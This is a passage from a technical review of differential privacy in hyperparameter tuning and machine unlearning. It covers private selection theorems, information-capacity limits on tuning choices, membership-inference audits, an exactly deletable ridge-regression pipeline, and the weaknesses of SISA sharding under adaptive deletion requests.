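The result for δ = 0 follows by taking both orders to infinity. In that limit Q has the same ε at both, so ε̂ = ε. The factor 1 − 1/λ̂ goes to 1, and the last two terms go to 0 because their denominators grow without limit while γ and E[K] stay fixed. What remains is

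ε′ = ε + (1 + η)ε = (2 + η)ε.

The geometric distribution (η = 1) gives Liu and Talwar's 3ε, and the logarithmic distribution (η = 0) gives 2ε.

The parameter η can also be negative. At η = −0.5 the limit is only 1.5ε, which is below Liu and Talwar's lower bound of 2ε. This doesn't contradict their bound, which applies only to methods that find the best candidate reasonably often. With η = −0.5, more than half of all searches stop after a single run, however large the mean number of runs is, because a few extremely long searches pull the mean up. When there are many candidates, this method therefore rarely finds the best one.

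### Twenty runs at ε = 1

The formulas give the following figures when each run has ε = 1, the mean number of runs is 20, and exactly one of 20 candidate settings is good.

| Number of runs | Limit on total ε | Chance of only one run | Chance of five runs or fewer | Chance of trying the good setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Geometric, η = 1 | 3 | 5% | 23% | 51% |
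| Logarithmic, η = 0 | 2 | 22% | 49% | 38% |
| η = −0.5 | 1.5 | 51% | 77% | 20% |

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a record was or wasn't in the data. After a single run with ε = 1, the observer's confidence can rise to at most 73%. After private tuning, it can rise to at most 88% with the logarithmic distribution and 95% with the geometric distribution. Under the limit of 20, it can rise to near certainty. These are worst cases, and audits are needed to measure how close real tuning comes to them.

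The last column of the table shows how often random picking misses the good setting. Even a fixed number of 20 random picks misses it 36% of the time, because some settings come up more than once and others not at all. A developer who tried every setting on the list would always find it. The logarithmic search has a lower privacy limit than the geometric one, but it misses the good setting 62% of the time, compared with 49%. Raising the mean number of runs makes a miss less likely and does not raise the privacy limit when δ = 0, but it takes more computation.

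For training with Gaussian noise, the increase is somewhat smaller. Papernot and Steinke illustrate their results with a run whose Rényi limit is 0.1λ at every order λ, which is roughly how private neural network training behaves. On its own, such a run has ε = 2.14 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With a logarithmic search of 20 runs on average, γ is about 0.011, and the bound is tightest near λ = 13 and λ̂ = 6.7. The four terms of the theorem are 1.30, 0.57, 0.67 and 0.25, which add up to 2.79. Converting this total back to the usual form gives ε = 3.65. Tuning therefore multiplies ε by 1.7, whereas adding up the privacy loss of 20 separate runs would give ε = 11.7, or 5.5 times the ε of one run.

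### The price in practice

For every η up to 1, the most likely value of K is 1, and Papernot and Steinke report that the chance of very few runs hindered their own experiments. They therefore also analysed the Poisson distribution, which stays close to its mean. With a mean of 20, it produces five runs or fewer less than once in 10,000 searches. However, it has no limit like 2ε or 3ε when δ = 0, because a rare outcome can still be far more likely with the record than without it. In the example with good and bad runs, a bad final result is about 10,000 times more likely with the record. The Poisson distribution does well once the developer accepts a small δ, because the bad result is rare.

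Papernot and Steinke tested this by tuning the learning rate of a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They repeated the search 500 times for each distribution, and the Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given total ε. Their calculations suggest that a negative binomial distribution with η = 0.5 is better when the developer wants a more thorough search and can accept a total ε of at least 4.

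They admit that a doubled or tripled ε could be prohibitive, and suggest that developers in this position publish two values, one for the final run alone and one for the whole search. Their theorem also covers only random search. Many developers search adaptively, using the results so far to choose the next setting, and this needs a separate analysis. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, cite work by Mohapatra and colleagues in which simply adding up the runs' Rényi privacy losses often gave a lower total than Liu and Talwar's method for moderate numbers of adaptive runs.

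Koskela and Kulkarni propose tuning on a small part of the data. The developer puts each record into a tuning set with probability q, say 10%, and runs the private search on that set alone. The final training run then uses the remaining records. Each person's record is therefore subject to the search's high privacy loss only with probability q. The total privacy loss ranges from that of a single training run, as q goes to 0, to that of the full search, as q goes to 1.

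A learning rate that works on 1,000 records may not work on 10,000. Koskela and Kulkarni keep the noise level, number of steps and sampling fraction fixed and multiply the learning rate by the ratio of the dataset sizes, so a best rate of 0.01 would become 0.1. The total noise that goes into the model then stays the same. This is a rule of thumb, and it failed for Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts its own step sizes, for which leaving the learning rate unchanged worked better. On several standard datasets, their method gave better accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's for the same ε. When q is 10%, it also needs about one-sixth as many gradient computations with a mean of 15 runs, and about one-eighth as many with a mean of 45.

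All of these methods assume that every candidate has the same ε. But a developer may also want to tune the noise level to find the strongest privacy at which the model is still good enough. If the candidates range from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1, the earlier theorems give a bound based on ε = 1. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that depends on which candidate wins. If the winner has parameter εᵢ, the total privacy loss is bounded by 2εᵢ + ε′, where ε′ is a small value that the developer sets. With a winner at ε = 0.2 and ε′ = 0.05, the bound is 0.45, even if the search also ran candidates with ε = 1 and compared their scores.

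In their algorithm, the developer draws one secret number k from a geometric distribution and runs each candidate i with probability e^(−εᵢk), so candidates with weaker privacy are less likely to run. Suppose one record makes a losing candidate j up to e^(εⱼ) times more likely to beat the winner i. Raising k by one makes j e^(εⱼ) times less likely to run, which cancels the change exactly. The same increase works for all the losing candidates at once, whatever their privacy parameters. The shift in k adds ε′ to the privacy loss, plus εᵢ because the winner also becomes less likely to run. The winner's own output adds another εᵢ.

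But candidates often drop out, so the developer has to enter each one many times. Suppose the developer wants a 90% chance of success, and one candidate gives a good result in half of its runs. Ghazi and colleagues' formula then requires up to 120 entries of that candidate if ε′ = εᵢ, and up to 2,397 if ε′ is half of εᵢ.

In three experiments, Ghazi and colleagues searched for the smallest ε that would reach a target score, and compared their method with one that keeps raising the privacy budget until a model passes. Their method reduced the average privacy loss from 0.55 to 0.28 for a regression on Twitter data, from 0.38 to 0.32 on MNIST, and from 0.54 to 0.23 on Gisette. However, the targets were low: 60% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Gisette, which has only two classes, so guessing would get half right. For simple counts with Gaussian noise, the method did much worse than one designed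 for that purpose. On the largest synthetic dataset, it answered 52 queries before its budget ran out, compared with 270 for the specialized method.

Scoring needs protection as well. If the developer scores models on validation records that played no part in training, the scores use no additional privacy budget for the training records, but an exact score can still reveal something about the people in the validation records. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) describes one way to handle this. The researchers cap the loss on each validation example at 5, so that no single example can dominate the average, and select the learning rate with a private version of that average. They measure their privacy budget with a parameter μ and reserve half of it for this step. Because the squares of μ add up across steps, the final training run still gets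 about 87% of the original μ. The researchers select only the learning rate this way. They fixed the other settings based on which values had tended to win in earlier searches.

Researchers often leave the privacy loss from tuning out of their guarantees. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026), a study of how much of a training record an attacker can rebuild, selects hyperparameters by validation score without counting this towards the privacy guarantee. It states that its guarantees cover each trained model but not the complete process, and that a deployment on sensitive data would need private selection. Leaving selection out is reasonable in an experiment meant to test a theory, but readers can't assume that a model's published ε covers the choice of hyperparameters unless the paper says so.

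If a developer tries to avoid the issue by tuning without privacy on other data and copying the result, the copied choices may work less well in private training. Papernot and Steinke point to earlier experiments in which the best activation function, a part of the network's architecture, differed between private and ordinary training. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the private fine-tuning of language models, where the developer may want to train only some of the model's parameters. The usual methods for picking those parameters don't account for the noise that private training adds. They also need to query the private data, which leaves less of the privacy budget for fine-tuning.

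### Recent results on private selection

Later theorems have mostly kept the factor of two and widened the conditions under which it holds. *Differentially Private Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2026) uses a 2023 selection method by Cohen and colleagues in which the total ε is (2 + γ) times that of one candidate, for any γ above zero that the developer chooses. The candidates may have a nonzero δ, in which case the δ of the whole selection is the sum of the candidates' δ values, multiplied by the number of times the method may try each one.

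Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2026), in *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing*, study a developer who tries settings one at a time, running each repeatedly, and stops at the first that succeeds often enough. The procedure reveals only whether to stop or go on. Because it doesn't release a trained model, its ε can be as small as the developer wants, even smaller than that of a single run, while the methods of Cohen and colleagues and of Ghazi and colleagues can't go below twice the ε of a single run. The new method also lets the developer change the required success rate from one setting to the next. Papernot and Steinke had criticized this approach to tuning because it required fixing a threshold in advance.

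Chaturvedi and colleagues prove that privacy limits how well any such test can distinguish good settings from bad ones. Suppose there are 20 settings, the developer allows a 10% chance of error, and each run and the whole test both have ε = 1. A test that reliably accepts settings that succeed half the time can't also guarantee to reject settings that succeed more than 0.7% of the time. If each run gets only a quarter of the total ε, that threshold rises to 17%. With a small total ε, the developer can therefore have a sharp comparison between settings or candidates with little noise, but not both. Training the final model also uses additional ε, because the test reveals only the chosen setting.

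### Every candidate run must itself be private

All of these theorems assume that the candidates already satisfy differential privacy. Liu and Talwar note that this is the weakest assumption that could work if the selection method treats the candidates as black boxes. Such a method has no information about how a candidate uses the data, so it cannot hide what that candidate reveals.

Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition. The standard private method, DP-SGD, shrinks any single example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds Gaussian noise before each update. Large models are usually trained without either step. Such a run has no finite ε, so theorems that double or triple ε give no finite bound on what tuning reveals.

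In the earlier example of 110 yeses and 90 noes, suppose the developer replaces the full comparison of the two penalties with Liu and Talwar's random search, averaging 20 runs, but still calculates the averages and scores exactly. With the deleted yes in the data, the search can release the model 0.1. Without it, the search can only release 0.0955 or 0. An observer who sees 0.1 therefore knows that the record was there, however the developer drew the number of runs. If the developer publishes only the winning penalty, the random search gives some protection, because it sometimes never tries one of the two options. But it is still 20 times as likely to choose the mean with the record as without it, and 200 times as likely if it averages 200 runs. With private candidates, the limit would have stayed at 3ε in both cases.

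Developers can meet the condition more easily when they fine-tune an existing language model, since private training takes less computation for a small dataset and a short run. If they also tune privately, the guarantee covers the people in the fine-tuning data, but not those in the data used to build the base model if its developers trained it and chose its settings without differential privacy.

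## The case that tuning choices carry too little information to matter

The number of options also limits how much information any tuning choice can carry, even when the training isn't private. A learning rate chosen from a list of 20 cannot contain a medical record or a page of text. On this view, a developer who removes deleted data from the weights can keep the old learning rate, because it reveals too little about those data to matter.

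### Counting the options

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Let D be the data and Y the option that the developer picks from a list of k. The mutual information I(D; Y) is the average number of bits that Y gives about D. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | D), where H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the choice and H(Y | D) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the data, because the search is partly random. The second term can't be negative, and the first is largest when all k options are equally likely. Therefore

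I(D; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ k.

For 20 learning rates, the limit is 4.3 bits.

Seeing which of k options was chosen can multiply an observer's chance of guessing any secret in the data by at most k. This is because an observer who hasn't seen the choice can pick one of the k options at random and guess the secret as if that option had been chosen, which will be true one time in k. If the secret is a nine-digit number that the observer could guess with a chance of one in a billion, seeing which of 20 learning rates was chosen raises the chance to at most 20 in a billion.

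The limit also applies to unlearning. If a developer retrains from scratch on only the retained data but keeps the old learning rate, the new model depends on the forget set only through that learning rate. Someone who has the retained data and every weight of the new model, but not the old model, therefore learns at most 4.3 bits about the forget set on average. By comparison, a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits.

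Other choices have many more options. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) describes a method for designing a small cell that the network repeats. Each cell has four internal nodes, and each node takes input from two earlier nodes, applying one of seven operations to each input. This allows about a billion possible cells, and the network uses two kinds. Data selection requires a yes-or-no decision for every item. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies selection from a public pool of about 12.8 million items.

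| Choice | Number of options | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from a list | 20 | 4.3 |
| Checkpoint | 100 | 6.6 |
| DARTS architecture with two cells | about 10¹⁸ | about 60 |
| Which of 12.8 million items to keep | 2 to the power of 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| Which of 7 billion weights to keep when pruning | 2 to the power of 7 billion | 7 billion |

These figures are upper limits, and nobody has measured leaks of this size. If one learning rate is best on 95% of the datasets that a developer might plausibly have, and the other 19 learning rates are each best on an equal share of the rest, the choice carries at most 0.5 bits. A rule that always keeps exactly a tenth of the 12.8 million items can carry at most about 6 million bits.

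The count must include every option that could have been chosen, which can be far more than the number of runs. An adaptive search over a continuous range may try only 20 learning rates, but different data would have led it to try different ones. If the developer stores the chosen rate as a 32-bit number, it can carry at most 32 bits of information about the data.

### A whole design in a few hundred bits

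Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, applied a similar count to entire network designs. They were concerned about overfitting, since thousands of teams had compared models on the same ImageNet photographs and copied whatever scored well. They imagined an expert who fell asleep just before the test images existed, and counted the bits needed to tell this expert how to reproduce a later model's performance. Anything the expert already knew takes very few bits to describe. "Train with momentum 0.9" is short because the technique is older than the test images. But the description must explain batch normalization in full, because it came later and researchers may have adopted it for doing well on those images.

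By this count, the image classifier ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, and another classifier, DenseNet-264, takes between 362 and 980. Each figure depends on how one measures English text and on whether the expert already knows AlexNet, an earlier network whose design may predate the test images.

A description of k bits can pick out at most 2^k designs, and with N test images it is unlikely that any of them has a test error more than roughly √(k/N) below its true error. ResNet-152 had an error of 4.49% on 50,000 images. Arora and Zhang calculate that its true error is at most 7.39% using the shortest description and 9.49% using the longest.

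Several years of design choices therefore carry at most about 1,000 bits of information on 50,000 images, an average of 0.02 bits per image. This is good evidence that the design doesn't store the images. But the average doesn't show how the bits are distributed, and in principle they could all concern a few unusual photographs.

### Tuning on the training data or on separate data

In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuning helps an attacker identify a model's training data. They trained pairs of image classifiers, using the same images for both models in a pair. They chose one model's hyperparameters with those same images, using 70% for training and 30% for scoring, and the other's with separate images from the same source. If tuning leaks information, the first model's training images should be easier to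 identify.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both pretrained on a large image collection, on 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained either without differential privacy or with it at ε = 8 or ε = 1. A 20-trial search chose the learning rate, the batch size and, in private training, the gradient clipping norm.

The attacker could query the final model but didn't know its hyperparameters. This makes LiRA harder, because shadow models imitate the target best when they share its settings. Of the two attacks, ACC-LiRA tunes each shadow model for accuracy, while KL-LiRA looks for settings that give the shadow models a similar distribution of losses to the target's. On models trained without privacy, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, KL-LiRA found about as many training images as an attacker who knew the settings, and ACC-LiRA found about a quarter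 as many. KL-LiRA's learning rates were also close to the real ones, so a developer can't rely on keeping a learning rate secret.

Pradhan and colleagues made 90 comparisons, covering five combinations of network, dataset and training size, three privacy levels, two attacks and three false positive rates. In three of them, the model tuned on its own training images was significantly more vulnerable at the 5% level, with the attack's true positive rate 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points higher. Chance alone would produce four or five such results in 90 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the three remained significant.

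The most extreme result had a p-value of about 0.0001, which the correction raised to 0.064. This correction is very cautious about a single extreme value. Multiplying the p-value by the number of tests instead gives about 0.01, which would count as significant. But for the same models and false positive rate, the stronger attack, KL-LiRA, found a difference of 2.0 points in the opposite direction. A real leak from tuning should help the stronger attack too, so the extreme result is probably noise or a peculiarity of ACC-LiRA.

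None of the private models showed a significant difference, even before the correction, and the largest increase was 0.2 points. But at ε = 1 the attacks were close to random guessing, so they could hardly have detected a small additional leak. Pradhan and colleagues warn that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, but they conclude that the effect is probably limited. The experiment makes a large average effect unlikely in fine-tuning of this kind. It can't rule out a leak of a fraction of a percentage point in the non-private models, because differences of one or two points appeared in both directions.

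### Audits of private tuning

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* that the theorems on private selection don't overstate the leak in the worst case. They construct a training algorithm that gives a bad, middling or good result, with probabilities that depend only on whether the number of records is even or odd. Each run has ε = 1, and the developer releases the best of a secret random number of runs, 1,000 on average. The developer releases the middling result 0.026% of the time if the number of records is even and 0.0013% of the time if it is odd. The ratio is 19.4, or e^2.96, just under the theorem's limit of e³.

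They then audited real private training. In an audit, someone runs the procedure many times, with or without one extra record, and an adversary guesses each time whether the record was there. The adversary's success gives a lower bound on ε. For example, if the adversary says "yes" in 50% of the runs with the record and 5% of the runs without it, the ratio is 10, so ε is at least 2.3, ignoring δ.

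The researchers trained image classifiers on 5,000 images and selected the best of 21 runs on average, with random learning rates, clipping lengths and numbers of steps. The adversaries saw every update of the winning run, which is far more than a model's users see. The weakest adversary had no control over the training images or the scoring. A stronger one controlled how the developer scored the runs, and for the strongest, the training set was also empty except for the extra record. Xiang and colleagues reported these results in the 2026 conference version, for an artificial extra record that is especially easy to detect:

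| Limit on ε for one run | General limit on ε after tuning | Measured, weakest adversary | Measured, controlled scoring | Measured, controlled scoring and empty training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | up to 1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | up to 2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | up to 4.68 |

With the weakest adversary, the measured leakage from tuning never reached the theoretical limit for a single run. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning adds little or no leakage in practice. But the same adversary might also fall short of that limit after a single run, so the table doesn't show how much leakage tuning adds.

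A cleaner simulation shows that selection does add some privacy loss. It replaced each training run with a draw from one of two distributions, depending on whether the record was present, and repeated the game 10 million times. With 1,000 to 2,000 runs on average, the measured ε reached 1.49 when each run had ε = 1, 2.87 when each had 2, and 5.03 when each had 4. In this idealized setting, the increase is well below what the general theorem allows.

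Xiang and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for noisy training. A single ε only crudely summarizes how well an adversary can do, so they use the full curve of the lowest false negative rate at each false positive rate. For 21 runs with ε = 1 each, this lowers the limit on ε after tuning from 1.86 to 1.55. Developers can therefore try more settings at roughly the same total ε. With about 144 runs on average instead of 21, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.2% to 44.8%.

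### One bit can expose one person

Whether someone's record was in the data is a yes-or-no question, so a single bit can answer it. The capacity argument limits how much a tuning choice reveals about the whole dataset on average, and that average can be small even if the choice reveals everything some people wanted to hide.

In the earlier example of 200 yes-or-no answers, the developer chooses between the mean and zero, so the choice carries at most one bit. Suppose each answer is like a fair coin flip, and an observer knows 199 of them. Usually the same option wins whatever the last answer is, so the choice reveals nothing about it. But about 4.6% of the time, the other answers are so close to the threshold that the last one determines the choice, and the observer can then infer that answer with certainty. The average leak is only 0.046 bits, but all of it comes from these rare cases.

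The one-bit limit doesn't cap the number of people at risk either. With 110 yeses and 90 noes, changing one yes to a no would flip the choice. Each of the 110 people who said yes is therefore exposed to an observer who knows everyone else's answer.

Differential privacy deals with this by protecting each person separately. Cuff and Yu (2016) prove in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* that it is essentially equivalent to a limit on the information the output gives about one record to someone who knows all the others, whatever the distribution of the data. A limit on the information about the whole dataset is weaker. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that differential privacy implies such a limit, but the limit doesn't imply differential privacy. Counting options therefore can't replace a privacy guarantee, although this doesn't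 mean that serious leaks are common.

### Unusual records and close contests

Outliers affect tuning choices more than typical records do. For example, eight outliers changed the best penalty weight for Papernot and Steinke's support vector machine. Pradhan and colleagues attacked ordinary CIFAR images and reported success rates over all of them. They didn't test records chosen for their influence on tuning, so their results don't rule out a higher risk for someone whose data are very unusual.

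In one audit, Xiang and colleagues used an extra record that was closer to an outlier, a handwritten digit among pictures of clothing, and the weakest adversary again stayed below the limit for one run. But the clipping in private training especially reduces the influence of outliers, so this result may not carry over to ordinary training.

Ordinary records can also decide which setting is chosen when scores are close. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' linear models, the winning penalty strength usually led by a single validation example. One deletion could therefore change the winner, even if the two settings performed almost equally well. Near-ties like the one among the 200 answers may not be rare when a developer compares many similar settings, and an audit that tests only typical records in cases where one setting clearly wins would miss them.

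### When small choices add up

The limits on how much information separate choices can carry add up. Ten settings with 20 options each can carry up to 43 bits, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A developer who retunes every week, choosing a learning rate from 20 options and publishing it each time, could reveal up to 225 bits in a year.

This weakens the argument more for membership than for content. Forty-three bits hold only about five characters of plain text, so all ten settings together can't store a paragraph from a deleted document. The settings could in principle identify a person, but only if the tuning procedure happened to encode that person's identity, which is unlikely when every setting depends on an average score over thousands of records.

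When a choice could carry a very large number of bits, counting them cannot show that it carries too little information to matter. The 12.8 million bits of a selection mask take up 1.6 megabytes, as much as the text of two or three novels, and a mask over 7 billion weights takes up 875 megabytes. Most of that capacity may reflect general properties of the data or chance, but only measurement can show whether it does. Wahdany and colleagues found that selection masks can reveal whose data guided the selection.

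### What the experiments did not attack

Xiang and colleagues audited only training with differential privacy, so their measurements can't support a claim about ordinary training. Pradhan and colleagues included models trained without differential privacy, and all three results that were significant before correction came from those models. The two studies' evidence about ordinary training therefore comes only from five small fine-tuning set-ups in which the researchers tuned two hyperparameters.

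The experiment by Pradhan and colleagues also differs from unlearning, because they trained both models in each pair on the images the attacker was looking for. They therefore measured how much tuning adds to a leak that training already causes. After exact unlearning, that leak is gone, and only the inherited tuning choices can reveal anything about the deleted records. A direct test would choose the settings with one group of records, train on another, and attack the first. Pradhan and colleagues trained models of this kind when they tuned on separate images, but they attacked only the training images.

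## The case that a whole pipeline can be made exactly deletable

A developer who chooses every setting again after each deletion doesn't need to know how much the old settings revealed. Repeating the whole search is slow, but a single deletion leaves most choices unchanged. For some simple models, a developer can prove which choices the deletion might have changed and check only those. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this idea to build an image classifier. After a deletion, the classifier is identical to the one the full pipeline, including tuning, would have produced without the deleted records.

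### A pipeline built on sums

The first stage turns each image into 1,024 numbers, called features. It applies 544 small hand-designed filters that respond to edges and colours, then shortens the result with a fixed random projection. Since the filters exist before any data arrive, no deletion can affect them.

The second stage fits a ridge regression to the labelled images. Let φ be an image's feature vector and y its label, written as a column with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The developer stores two sums over the images,

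G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ,

and computes the weights as W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where λ is the penalty strength and I is the identity matrix. To delete an image, the developer subtracts its terms from both sums and solves again, which gives the same weights as refitting from scratch.

The third stage picks λ from eight candidates between 0.3 and 1,000, using scores on 1,000 validation images. In the last stage, self-training, the model labels 44,000 unlabelled images with its best guesses, and the developer adds these images to the sums at a reduced weight and repeats the fit, three times in all. Subtraction alone can't undo these two stages, because a deletion moves the weights slightly, which may change the winning λ or the label for some image. A changed label then affects the next fit.

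### The margin rule

For the labelled images, the deletion changes the weights by exactly

W′ − W = (G′ + λI)⁻¹ Σ φ(φᵀW − yᵀ),

where the sum runs over the deleted images and G′ is G after the subtraction. The change is small when there are few deleted images and the model already fitted them well. Let s be the most by which W′ − W can stretch a vector of length one. The gap between two classes' scores for an image then changes by at most √2 · s · ‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the length of its feature vector. If the top class leads by more than that, the model's guess can't change, and the developer can skip the image.

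Suppose a developer has 18 labelled pictures of cats and dogs, each with either pointed ears or a long snout. (This example is not from the paper.) Nine have pointed ears (eight cats and one dog), and nine have long snouts (two cats and seven dogs). With λ = 1, each weight is the number of pictures with that feature and label, divided by 9 + 1. Pointed ears count 0.8 towards "cat" and 0.1 towards "dog", and a long snout counts 0.2 towards "cat" and 0.7 towards "dog".

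The owner of the dog with pointed ears now asks for deletion. The weights for pointed ears become 8/9 ≈ 0.889 and 0, and those for a long snout stay the same. The changes are 0.089 and −0.1, so s = 0.134, and no lead can change by more than 0.189 times the length of a picture's feature vector. The developer checks three unlabelled pictures, which show the two features to different degrees:

| Ears, snout | Cat and dog scores before | Lead | Most the lead can change | Cat and dog scores after |
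|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.19 | no need to compute |
| 1, 2 | 1.2, 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.29, 1.40 |
| 2, 3 | 2.2, 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 2.38, 2.10 |

The developer can skip the first picture. The developer has to check the second, but the guess is still "dog". The guess for the third changes to "cat". The next round of self-training uses the corrected guess, and the developer applies the rule again with the new weights.

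The same rule works for choosing λ by accuracy. The developer keeps a record of which validation images each candidate got right, and rechecks only those with a small lead. If the score is squared error, the developer can compute every candidate's new score directly from the stored sums. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses similar margin conditions for ridge regression to certify, without retraining, that an unlearned model picks the same top class as a retrained one.

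### 2,400 requests

On CIFAR-10, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 220 requests to delete a single image and 20 to delete ten at once, from the labelled, unlabelled and validation images. After each request, they reran the entire pipeline for comparison. They ran these tests with both the hand-written features and features from an unchanged copy of DINOv2, a public image model from Meta. Further runs on CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet and in new deletion orders brought the total to 2,400 requests. Every time, the deletion method gave the same λ and the same predicted labels as the rerun, and the weights agreed to within one part in 100 billion. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle flip a near-tie, but none did.

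In the same experiment, deleting one of the 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images changed the winning λ 20% of the time with hand-written features and 6% of the time with DINOv2. Neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of about three, so in those cases a method that kept the old λ would have used a quite different penalty from a developer who chose again. Suriyakumar and Wilson built their counterexample on a change of this kind, which here occurred with ordinary photographs. However, the candidates were nearly tied, so the changes are weak evidence about accuracy, and a single record would probably matter less in a larger dataset.

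With DINOv2 features, deleting an unlabelled image typically took 20 milliseconds and deleting a labelled one took 179, compared with 971 for a rerun. Most of the saving comes from storing the sums, and the margin rule helps mainly with unlabelled images. With 100 or 200 classes the savings were smaller, and deleting a labelled image was only about three times faster than a rerun. The developer also has to store the features of every unlabelled and validation image, which took up to 1.14 gigabytes in these tests. These features are also data about individual records, so each deletion has to remove the requester's entries from the store.

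### What the guarantee leaves out

The fully deletable classifier is weak. With 1,000 labels, it classified 49.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and self-training lowered this to 45.5%. With 45,000 labels, ridge regression on the same features reached 66%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reached about 93%.

Accuracy was 98% with DINOv2 features and 1,000 labels, but the guarantee then covers only the images used for the later stages. A person whose photograph helped train DINOv2 can't have it removed this way. Choices that DINOv2's developers made with their data, such as which images to keep, also stay in place.

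Even the hand-written version had a small leak at first, because the researchers multiplied all the features by a constant computed from 2,000 training images. Deletion was exact only if that constant was taken as given. They later computed it from random noise instead, which lowered it from 8.36 to 4.88 and changed the winning λ from 300 to 100, with little effect on accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the list of eight candidates, the number of self-training rounds and the weight on unlabelled images are fixed. If a developer had tuned any of these on the same data, deletion would not undo that choice.

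### Settings shared across shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, a scheme that trains a separate sub-model on each shard of the data and works with any kind of model. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the copy saved just before its slice was added and retrains that sub-model from there. On a dataset of shopping records, using 20 shards of 50 slices each made deletion 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, deletion was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the correct label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

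The sub-models share settings, although they never exchange weights or gradients. Bourtoule and colleagues use the same architecture and hyperparameters for every shard, and they define retraining as "keeping all other training hyperparameters the same". Suppose a record in the third shard influenced the choice of learning rate for all 20 sub-models. After the deletion, the developer retrains the third sub-model at the old rate, and the other 19 keep the weights trained at that rate. If the rate would have been different without the deleted record, all 20 sub-models carry a trace of that record.

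Bourtoule and colleagues noticed the same problem in another part of their system. They considered training a controller to weight each sub-model's vote, but the developer might then have to retrain the controller after a deletion. They judged the small gain in accuracy not worth the possible retraining and recommended combining the votes without using training data. The same reasoning applies to a shared learning rate. *FedShard* (2025), a later shard method, bases its proof on the premise that a record has no effect if it is absent from the training data and did not affect the initial weights. Both conditions would still hold if the learning rate had been tuned on that record.

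A developer could tune each shard on its own data, so that a deleted record affects only one shard's settings. But after a deletion, choosing again among 20 settings for that shard takes 20 training runs, as many as training all 20 sub-models once, so sharding no longer saves time. Settings fixed in advance, or tuned on data that nobody can ask to delete, don't need to be chosen again, though they may suit the training data less well.

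Some newer variants share more between shards to regain accuracy. In *IDSISA* (2026), a retrained sub-model also learns from the outputs of the other sub-models. The method's bound on the remaining influence is heuristic, so the deletion is no longer exact.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

People may ask for deletion because of what a published model revealed. In an example from *Forget Unlearning* (2022), security researchers demonstrate an attack on a minority group's data, and members of that group then ask for their records to be removed. Such requests are called adaptive. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that they can break SISA's deletion guarantee even when SISA's settings are fixed.

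In one example, a dataset contains every record twice. The developer splits it at random into three shards, and each sub-model memorizes the labels in its shard. The ensemble needs two votes out of three, so it gets a record right only if the two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. Someone requests deletion of exactly the records that the ensemble gets right. In every remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so the ensemble now gets everything wrong. A developer who retrained from scratch would split the remaining data at random again and get about two-thirds right.

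The published answers revealed the random split, the deletion requests depended on that split, and SISA kept using it. Gupta and colleagues also attacked real image classifiers whose sub-models were public. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose sub-model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. The result differed measurably from what retraining would give. Adding modest noise during training stopped this attack but reduced accuracy somewhat. Their theorem gives a general defence that uses differential privacy to hide the random choices rather than the data, but they concede that its constants are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

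A pipeline that makes no random choices avoids the problem, because each published model depends only on the records that remain, regardless of what prompted the deletion requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' classifier has this property, since it fixes its random projection before any data arrive and never re-splits the data. They also simulated a pipeline that builds its features from six records chosen at random from 60. When a requester saw those six and deleted six others, the pipeline kept all six original choices. Retraining on the remaining 54 records would have picked an average of 0.67 of them again.

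### Why exact deletion can expose the person who asked

In the example with cats and dogs, the deletion raised the weight of pointed ears for "cat", lowered it for "dog", and didn't change the weights for long snouts. Anyone who compares the two models can tell that the deleted picture showed a dog with pointed ears, which they could not have learned from the new model alone.

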